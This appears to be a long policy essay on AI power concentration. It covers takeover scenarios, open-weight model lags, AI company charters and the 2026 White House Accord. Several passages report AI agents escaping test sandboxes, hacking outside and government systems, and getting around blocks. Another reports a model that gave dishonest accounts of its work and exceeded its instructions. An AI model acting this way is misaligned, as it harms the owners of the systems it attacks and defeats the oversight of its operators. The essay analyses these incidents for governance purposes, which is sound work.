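Cotra explains how one company might get that far ahead. The steps are these:

1. The leading companies are now only a few months apart.
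2. AI begins to do most AI research, and progress becomes much faster.
3. A lead of the same few months now amounts to a much larger lead in ability.
4. The leader's system becomes so capable that neither ordinary institutions nor rival systems can defend against it.
5. The police and the army have to rely on the leader's own AI for protection against that AI.

At that point the company could supply the government with a model that is actually loyal to the company. Or it could keep the model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military.

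Cotra acknowledges that the third and fourth steps depend on how much progress speeds up. If progress stays gradual, a three-month lead does not become a much larger advantage, and rivals can catch up. A government also has physical power over a company as long as the company has no weapons, because police can enter its data centres and cut off the electricity. The argument about replacing soldiers and officials is stronger because it requires only AI that is good enough for the job and a leader whom nobody stops from deploying it, not a sudden jump in ability.

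One objection concerns who would do it. Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thought a government takeover of the AI companies much more likely, with the executive branch deciding what the models aim for and when they are released. This changes who might seize power more than it changes the danger, since Davidson and colleagues worry as much about heads of state as about company bosses. Another reader, Nate Sharpe, asked why people should not try to avoid the second step altogether, which would mean slowing AI research.

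A would-be dictator might also lose control of the AI, since a system able to overthrow a government might not hand over power afterwards. That risk could deter a cautious plotter, but it should not reassure anyone else, because a plotter would have to remove the human checks on the system to use it.

### What would stop them?

Competition is the obvious protection, because it would keep any one company from getting far ahead. But Cotra points out that a closer race leaves less time for safety precautions, as in the race model. It would also be hard to keep several companies level.

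Davidson and colleagues would instead limit what any holder can do with its lead. Companies would write and enforce rules that bar anyone, including their own executives, from using their models to seize power. Auditors would search the models for hidden loyalties. Companies would share their best systems with several independent parties, and governments would buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier, so that no single model controlled all of it.

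Cotra is interested in two legal requirements. Companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally. They would also have to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive to change this secretly. A third party would have to verify compliance with both requirements.

In April 2026, the sale requirement would have forced Anthropic either to sell Claude Mythos Preview to anyone who could pay, including attackers, or to stop using it internally. A narrower duty to give government testers and vetted outsiders access to any model the company uses internally would keep some of the requirement's protection without giving criminals access. But somebody would still have to decide who counts as vetted.

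Having AI obey the law is a better aim than having it obey a company, but it offers less protection against a government that writes the laws. For that case, Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons be subject to courts and legislation as well as commanders, perhaps with a judicial "off switch", and that governments not use fully autonomous weapons at home. He also proposes that anyone facing government action have a right to advice from an AI at least as capable as the one the government uses against them.

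Amodei has an obvious interest in how governments treat AI companies, and he offers Anthropic's own trust as an example of good practice. But his main conclusion is less convenient for him, since he worries that it isn't safe to entrust AI fully to either governments or companies, and he wants checks on both.

All of these safeguards except buying from several suppliers depend on detection. A rule against secret loyalties, for example, is only as effective as auditors are at finding them, and nobody can yet reliably determine a model's aims from its weights. Buying from several suppliers is therefore one of the more practical suggestions, although it works only if the suppliers' models do not share a fault.

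### Do open weights spread control?

Publishing a model's weights creates more holders than any of these proposals, and the developer can't cut them off afterwards.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, acknowledges the benefits of open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Users can run such a model privately, without sending data to the developer. They can also adapt it, and they don't have to worry that the developer will change or retire it. Researchers can do safety work that requires access to the weights.

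Developers of open models also argue that wider access helps defenders. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported that when the Chinese company Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, it argued that small security teams and maintainers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools too. Both groups had to apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Z.ai planned to release the weights about two weeks after the announcement and to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users.

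That last restriction is hard to maintain once people can retrain the model themselves, and sometimes they hardly need to. When the non-profit SaferAI gave the earlier GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and risky biology tasks, the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI notes that a developer who publishes the weights also loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users and improve the safeguards.

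Open weights also spread control less evenly than the word "open" suggests. The file for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, a non-profit that campaigns for open models, lists 64 or more specialised chips in its set-up for running it. Mozilla calls the model open but says most people who have it can't run it. Models small enough for one server or one chip score noticeably lower. Most people therefore use the largest open models through a hosting company, which can monitor users or turn them away, though they can look for another host.

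Open weights spread the power to use and modify a model much more than the power to build its successor. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten that developers used most in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and seven of those eight were built in China. The few companies that train these models choose what comes next and can stop publishing whenever they like.

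Open weights are a useful but limited check on a would-be dictator. They make it harder for one company to deny everyone else a capable model. But if one developer's lead began to grow as Cotra describes, an open model a few months behind would offer little protection, and the leading developer would also have more chips to run its own model.

### How far behind are the open models?

How long a few firms can keep a dangerous ability to themselves depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag using a score designed to compare models over time. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

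Other measurements give longer gaps, particularly for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a general lag of four months and a cyber lag of six to seven months. In July, AISI estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

| Source (2026) | What it measured | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
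| Raschka, December | General ability, American models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May | General ability, average since January | Best at each time | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and models, so their figures do not show that the cyber gap widened again over the summer. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that closed models made in April.

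The three-month figure may be too short. Raschka counts only models that the public could use, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Public tests may also overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests whose questions anyone could see and eight to ten months on private ones. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi suspected that Kimi K3 did better on benchmarks than in practice, and guessed in July that it was about six months behind.

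The gap can be small for particular skills. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on one measure of building exploits in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if people distrust open ones, but Z.ai had also described its model as approaching Anthropic's restricted systems, though still well behind the newer Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic had expected other companies to need 6 to 12 months.

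### Can a developer remove the danger before release?

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it. The company removed cyberattack material from the model's training data and exercises, while keeping general programming skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported in October 2026 that the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The model still did better than its predecessor.

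Deleting training material is a more durable precaution than teaching a model to refuse, because a user can't switch a missing skill back on. But this model still had the skill. It lost less than ten points, presumably because a system that is good at writing and understanding software needs little extra training to find flaws in it. A well-equipped user could also train the model further on some of the deleted material.

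Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A developer can meet that standard and still give everyone an ability that was restricted a few months earlier. Still, the episode shows that the makers of open models can act before they release the weights, and that at least one of them was willing to give up some performance. In the same month, the Chinese government proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software, and restrictions on tools that search for vulnerabilities.

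### What can a fence around a few firms achieve?

On present evidence, a government can control the most dangerous AI abilities by supervising three or four leading companies, but only for months. Some plans for governing AI depend on this control. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that the agencies no longer think it possible to confine powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users.

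"Moot" goes too far, because six months is long enough to find and fix many flaws. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. The lag's value depends on who gets access during those months and how fast they work. A hospital or water company that receives the closed model in month five, or has nobody to install the fixes, gains almost nothing from it. Fixes can also help attackers at first. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update.

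A delay is worth much less where defence is slow or impossible. If a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, six months would not be enough to develop, make and distribute a vaccine. A plan for abilities like that would have to stop the release of the weights altogether, so it would have to cover every developer able to train such a model, including those in China and those that publish their work.

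The same problem affects any agreement to slow down. If only the American leaders paused for three months, Moonshot could use the time to catch up in general ability, assuming it kept up its pace. Its progress might slow too, because Chinese developers appear to learn partly from the outputs of American models, and thezvi thought Kimi K3 had done so to some extent. But the leading companies could not count on that, so each would have a reason to refuse the pause unless the open-weight developers joined it. That would take an agreement between governments.

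## Can a company's own charter hold it to the public interest?

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and must look after the shareholders' financial interests. A company that wants to put something else ahead of profit can make promises, as Google did with "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus. Ortutay (2026) points out in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that those words had no legal force. A company can also write its aims into its charter, the founding document it files with a state government. The charter can widen what directors may consider, take votes away from most shareholders, or let an outside body choose the board. OpenAI and Anthropic have combined these measures in different ways.

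### What do the directors of a public benefit corporation owe?

Both companies are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley quoted by Ortutay, illustrates the difference from an ordinary corporation with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to own a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

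Delaware law, which governs both AI companies, also requires directors to consider the interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects, but it does not fix how much weight each interest gets. A court will uphold the directors' decision if they informed themselves, had no personal conflict of interest and reached a result that someone of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. That standard would probably protect a decision to release a model early or to hold it back.

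The directors owe no duty to the public. A hospital that loses its records to a criminal using an AI model may have other legal claims, but it cannot sue the directors for giving its interests too little weight. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can bring that suit. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before Anthropic's listing, a 2% stake would have been worth $30 billion, so the listing made it much easier for shareholders to qualify.

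Few shareholders have a reason to sue, though. A shareholder who sues because a company neglected humanity is usually asking for a remedy that would lower the value of their own shares, and the legal standard favours the directors. The company must report to shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but the law does not require an outside audit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says people immersed in Silicon Valley may not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

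The legal form therefore allows directors to be careful but does little to require it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that the form does not make directors accountable to anyone besides shareholders. For that reason, both companies have added a body that chooses directors and is supposed to guard the mission.

### OpenAI: from nonprofit to Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with no duty to make money for investors. Donations could not pay for the computing it wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the earliest backers. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and put the mission ahead of the investors.

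On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nobody seriously disputed its legal right to do so. But Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

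The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his replacement. A board that oversees an AI company faces the same limit on its power, because most of the company's value lies in people who can leave together.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its nonprofit would give up control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. A recapitalisation in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation and removed the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, plus the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest.

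The Foundation's power does not depend on the size of its stake. It alone appoints the directors of the business, and it can remove them. The attorneys general made their consent depend on several further conditions:

- On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, and can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
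- The committee's chair may not be a director of the business, but may attend all of its board meetings.
- OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The first condition is stricter than Delaware's ordinary rule because it excludes profit from consideration altogether for one class of decisions. The conditions also give public officials a way to intervene that they would not normally have with a public benefit corporation.

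However, nearly every Foundation director also sits on the board of the business, as the legal scholar Jesse Fried notes in a Fortune (2026) report. He says Altman himself selected the current board. Fried does not think the directors are any more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023, although he doubts they will do "anything crazy" soon. He also thinks the 2023 attempt to protect safety left it worse off overall.

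Altman's influence over the board makes another dismissal unlikely. The committee's power to stop a release may still be useful, because using it would not require removing a popular chief executive. Staff might accept a two-month delay much more readily than they accepted Altman's dismissal.

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was an early donor, sued in 2024 to enforce its original promise, arguing that Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding, and OpenAI kept its new structure. Because the case was decided on timing, it did not settle what a founder or donor can do when a nonprofit laboratory changes course. In practice, the two attorneys general remain the main outside enforcers.

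### Anthropic: a trust with no money at stake

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and gave their company a different kind of guardian, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust has no financial stake in the company it guards. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the trust as outside counsel, describe its original design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, whose only real use is to elect and remove directors. Anthropic phased in this power, and the trust reached a majority of the board only in April 2026, according to an announcement quoted by the business ethicist Ewan Kingston.

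Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed these four in October, when a fifth seat was empty. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

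These are independent people with experience of large institutions, but none is known mainly for AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. It may be good at spotting a conflict of interest or a reckless budget, but less good at judging whether a technical team has tested a model properly.

The trust has also been slow to use its main power. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors it had chosen, resigned in May 2026, a month after the trust gained its majority on the board. Five months later the trustees had not replaced him, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties.

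### What changed when Anthropic sold shares to the public?

Under Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its November 2026 listing, the trust keeps its power over most board seats. Reports differ slightly on the details. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) says the trust has four of the seven seats and the founders effectively control the other three.

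The trust nominates the director for the fourth seat, but the board's nominating committee must consent before that director can join or leave, according to HeadTopics' edited version of an Associated Press report. The founders are expected to control that committee, according to the same report, and Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, is on it. Stock exchange rules normally require nominating committee members to be independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes the company a "controlled company". This exemption helped Amodei, a founder, join a committee that can limit the trust.

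The founders' single special share outvotes everyone on all other matters put to shareholders. The seven founders each have one vote on how to cast it, so four people can decide. Lichtenberg explains that if they cannot reach a majority, the share follows the split among public shareholders, and that it disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to take over the board by buying shares.

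Suppose the trustees wanted to delay a powerful new model and Dario Amodei wanted to release it. Neither they nor the trust can simply order a delay or dismiss him, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* makes clear. They would have to work through the board:

1. The trustees ask the directors they elected to oppose the release, and replace any who refuse.
2. They can do this freely for three seats. For the fourth they need the nominating committee, if the Associated Press account is right.
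3. With four votes, the board can order the delay or appoint a new chief executive. With three, it needs help from a director whom the founders in effect chose.
4. If the founders object strongly enough, they can try to abolish the trust.

According to NPR, the last step requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether a model needed more testing. Mowshowitz reads the document the same way. In both accounts, the founders need the employees' support, which suggests that the founders' special share does not give them a majority by itself.

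This protects the trust well against outside investors, because a single founder can save it by refusing to dissolve it, but poorly against the founders and staff acting together, which is close to what defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. The founders and staff also have a larger financial incentive now. NPR reports that each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion and that about 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each.

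An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised the possibility that the trust agreement left the trustees without real power. The agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, when loops called for Anthropic to release it along with a voting agreement that might restrict which directors the trust could elect. The terms NPR reports partly address this concern. The trustees do have power, and the people they are supposed to check can take it away only by agreeing unanimously and winning a vote in public.

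| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | OpenAI Foundation, a charity | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Directors it chooses | All | Four of seven, one of them possibly with a committee's consent |
| Financial stake | About 26% at the recapitalisation | None |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, through its safety committee | Only through the directors it elects |
| Main weakness | Its directors mostly also run the business | Founders and staff can unite to abolish it |
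| Public officials with a hold on it | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | None with a comparable role |

Anthropic's oversight body is more independent than OpenAI's, but OpenAI's has the more useful power, which is to halt a release directly. A better design would give that power to a body with no financial stake.

### Can employees act as a check?

Employees know more about a model than any trustee does, and two of them left in autumn 2026 because of what they had seen. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk after his resignation. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade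 above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Hubinger was speaking for himself and not the company, but his estimate shows that Coxon's fear was not a fringe view there. He and Coxon apparently disagreed about whether the company's current conduct was acceptable.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is more direct evidence about internal checks, because he led the writing of the company's safety reports. He called OpenAI's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

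Two resignations cannot show how either company usually behaves, because people who leave in protest are more critical than those who stay, and outsiders cannot check Robinson's complaint against the files he worked on. The resignations do suggest that a well-placed employee may find it easier to raise an alarm by resigning than to persuade management, but resigning also leaves the company with one fewer internal critic. OpenAI's employees had enormous power in 2023, when nearly all of them acted together, but they used it to bring back a chief executive. One or two people worried about safety have far less power unless a board, regulator or court takes up their case.

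The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. Such a committee could give someone in Robinson's position a place to take a complaint. The committee would help more if staff could approach it without going through the chief executive, and if it had to record what it did with each warning.

### Does market pressure defeat the charter anyway?

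In an August 2026 essay, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that people who feared corporate AI founded both laboratories, and that market incentives then turned them into the kind of corporation their founders had feared. A frontier model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. Competitors offer similar models, some of them free. The company therefore has to earn its money back quickly, whatever its charter requires.

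The best answer to them is that the market puts pressure on managers in several ways, and a charter can block some of them. Shareholders can vote out cautious directors, sue them, or sell the company to a less scrupulous buyer. Anthropic has blocked most of these routes. According to the filing, quoted by Lichtenberg, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, and the company's legal form protects directors who give up profit for the mission. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warned investors it might delay or abandon business for the same reason.

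Investors bought the shares despite the warning. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the public benefit status could lead some of them to discount the stock, yet the offering was the largest on record. Founders also commonly keep most of the votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Investors may accept such a charter because they trust the founders, or because they do not expect the mission to cost them much.

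Anthropic has also turned down money by refusing certain military uses and keeping Claude Mythos Preview off the open market. These decisions count against the claim that companies always put profit first. They are weaker evidence that the charter works, because managers who already wanted to be careful made both. Nobody yet knows what the trust would do if the managers wanted the opposite. Sarah Kreps similarly says the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

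Protection from shareholders can even work against safety, because it lets founders ignore investors who are worried about harm as well as those who want more profit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* gives the example of Meta, which for years resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject.

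No arrangement of voting rights removes the other kinds of market pressure. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that it brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, so it did not urgently need new investors. But it had also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, about six times its cash, and it can pay only if its sales keep growing. Customers can leave for a rival, and employees whose wealth is in shares lose money if the price falls.

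Schneier and Sanders therefore go too far in treating the companies' governance as almost irrelevant. Their argument is strongest against the hope that a charter could make one company pause for a year while its competitors moved ahead. They propose nationalising the companies if markets reject them. That would replace the shareholders, but a public laboratory would still face some pressure from foreign rivals.

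### Which levers can a charter bind?

A charter works best on decisions that go through the board and that outsiders can observe. Release timing is the clearest case, since a committee can block a release and anyone can see whether the model went on sale. Access and permitted uses are similar because a board can refuse a customer or forbid a use, although it may have to resist a government that wants the opposite.

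Profits are even easier to commit to the public interest, because people can count shares. OpenAI's Foundation owns part of the business, and Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock into a fund for public benefit. Each of Anthropic's founders has also pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but that pledge depends on the founders, not the charter.

The trustees have only partial control over the weights. According to loops, before the listing Anthropic had to tell the trust in advance if it planned to transfer a sufficiently capable model, which would give the trustees time to oppose a sale. This duty does not prevent theft. The trustees also cannot easily supervise the rules a model is trained to follow, because a purpose as broad as the benefit of humanity does not specify what the model should refuse. They would need their own technical staff to discover whether someone had quietly changed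 the model.

A charter gives a company almost no control over chips and compute, which mostly belong to other companies, and none over a competitor's models. Anthropic seems to accept this limit. Mowshowitz interprets its filing as saying that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it without waiting for its rivals, but would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did the same.

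## Can the AI industry police itself?

A charter binds only the company that adopts it. Rules that covered every leading developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, and the industry could in principle write and enforce those rules itself. Two versions of this idea appeared in 2026. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body, which does not exist yet, that would test models and eventually keep those that failed off the American market. In September, six companies signed a much weaker agreement at the White House.

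### What did the six companies sign?

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the new term for AI that Trump ordered federal agencies to use the same day. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

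The Accord is one page long. According to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
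2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The Accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on several with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

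| Layer | What the companies agreed in December | What each company still decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum is |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | The team's size and powers |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Whom to hire, and when the audit must be finished |
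| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | What to do about a bad report, and whether to publish it |

The Accord contains no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that ignores it breaks no new law. The auditor's reports go to the company's own directors, so nobody outside the company has a right to see the results. The Accord also sets no rules for choosing the auditor, so a company could hire a lenient one or replace a strict one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document establishes neither a common auditor appointed by the government nor a single method of testing.

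The auditor's task is also limited to assessing whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so weak controls would pass if they worked as designed.

Existing law gives AI companies' promises a little force. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive their customers, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them. A company could therefore face legal action for boasting of an audit it had never commissioned, but probably not for keeping quiet about an audit it had failed, unless it had told the public or its investors something different.

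### The case for letting companies go first

The companies can act quickly. All the December deadlines fall within about four months of the signing, and Congress rarely passes a law on a new technology that fast. The companies' engineers also know how they trained each model and can read records of its behaviour that no outsider sees. A government inspector would need months to learn as much.

Supporters can also present the Accord as a step towards law. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". By the time that happened, auditors would have some experience of examining frontier companies, and legislators could copy whatever had worked.

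But the people behind the Accord disagree about whether it is a first step. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks thinks existing laws on fraud and product liability are largely sufficient. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes the Accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June executive order on government vetting. A voluntary scheme can help bring about a law, but it can also help the law's opponents argue that it is unnecessary.

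### Would the Accord have prevented the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated testing environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then reviewed its agents' other activity and, in the week before the Accord, disclosed that some of them had also used American government websites in ways it had not intended.

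The three federal cases differ a good deal, as Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* explains:

- Agents collected public information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. OpenAI found no sign that they had reached private data or changed anything.
- An agent got into a Census Bureau data service with a developer's login credentials, which it had found online. The data was public, but this was not the permitted way to reach it.
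- An agent that appeared to come from OpenAI tried a rudimentary hack of the Education Department's civil rights website, and failed. Transluce, an AI security firm, found the evidence, and OpenAI was still investigating.

None of this did much damage, but it is worrying because the agents Transluce examined were often doing ordinary research. When a website blocked them, some looked for other ways in, including security weaknesses, although nobody had asked them to hack anything.

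The Accord's first layer covers this behaviour, so better controls might have caught it. But two employees had warned OpenAI executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times report carried in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time, and they added no security measures. OpenAI's spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously but recognises that it needs to move faster.

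Those two employees were doing the job that the Accord gives to the internal team, and they were overruled to keep the release schedule. A formal team would do better only if it could delay a test or appeal to someone above the executives. The Accord requires companies to "empower" the team but doesn't specify what it may stop. According to employees, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the company's day-to-day security decisions. He also signed the Accord for OpenAI.

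The board committee would have added little, because OpenAI already had one. Its foundation's Safety and Security Committee had the power to require precautions throughout the summer, but it could act only on information that reached it, and the agents still escaped.

The outside auditor looks more useful, since outsiders found the attempt on the Education Department. But Transluce's findings became public, while an auditor under the Accord reports to the company that hired it. OpenAI told the agencies about the summer's incidents only in September, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that it had not disclosed some of them as quickly as it would have liked, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. The Accord doesn't require a company to tell website owners when its agents attack their sites. Requiring this within a few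 days would probably have helped the agencies more than any of the four layers.

OpenAI's rivals have had similar trouble. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed cases in which their models escaped testing environments and attacked outside systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and critic of the company, blames OpenAI's poor security and sloppy training for much of its record, but he thinks the other companies are not much better.

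### Does the model OpenAI held back count in favour of self-policing?

On 28 September, the day before the signing, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that, in tests, the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

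Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. A model that always stops to ask permission is of little use. The new model persisted better than earlier ones when a task became difficult, but this apparently also made it more likely to exceed its instructions.

This is evidence that internal tests can stop a release. The decision was a sacrifice for OpenAI because it came a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched models. But OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so an outsider could not have told whether an earlier model had come equally close to failing. Another badly behaved model would also have been unusually damaging after a summer of embarrassing disclosures. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would make the same choice in a quiet year with a rival ahead of it.

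Holding back a model also doesn't restrict its use inside the company. Many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. The Accord has the right scope in this respect because its controls apply during training, whereas under most plans for outside review, including Hassabis's, the review starts shortly before a model goes on sale.

### How would Hassabis's standards body work?

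Hassabis wants the United States to create a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a body funded by an industry that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. A model would go through it in these steps:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and a threshold on each. A model that meets the thresholds is "Frontier-class", and its developer is a "Frontier Lab".
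2. The lab gives the body access to the model up to 30 days before release. At first this is voluntary.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It also checks whether agents deceive people or try to get around safety rules. Federal agencies and the national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. After release, the lab and the body work together on any critical weakness that appears.
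5. Once the tests prove reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the American market.

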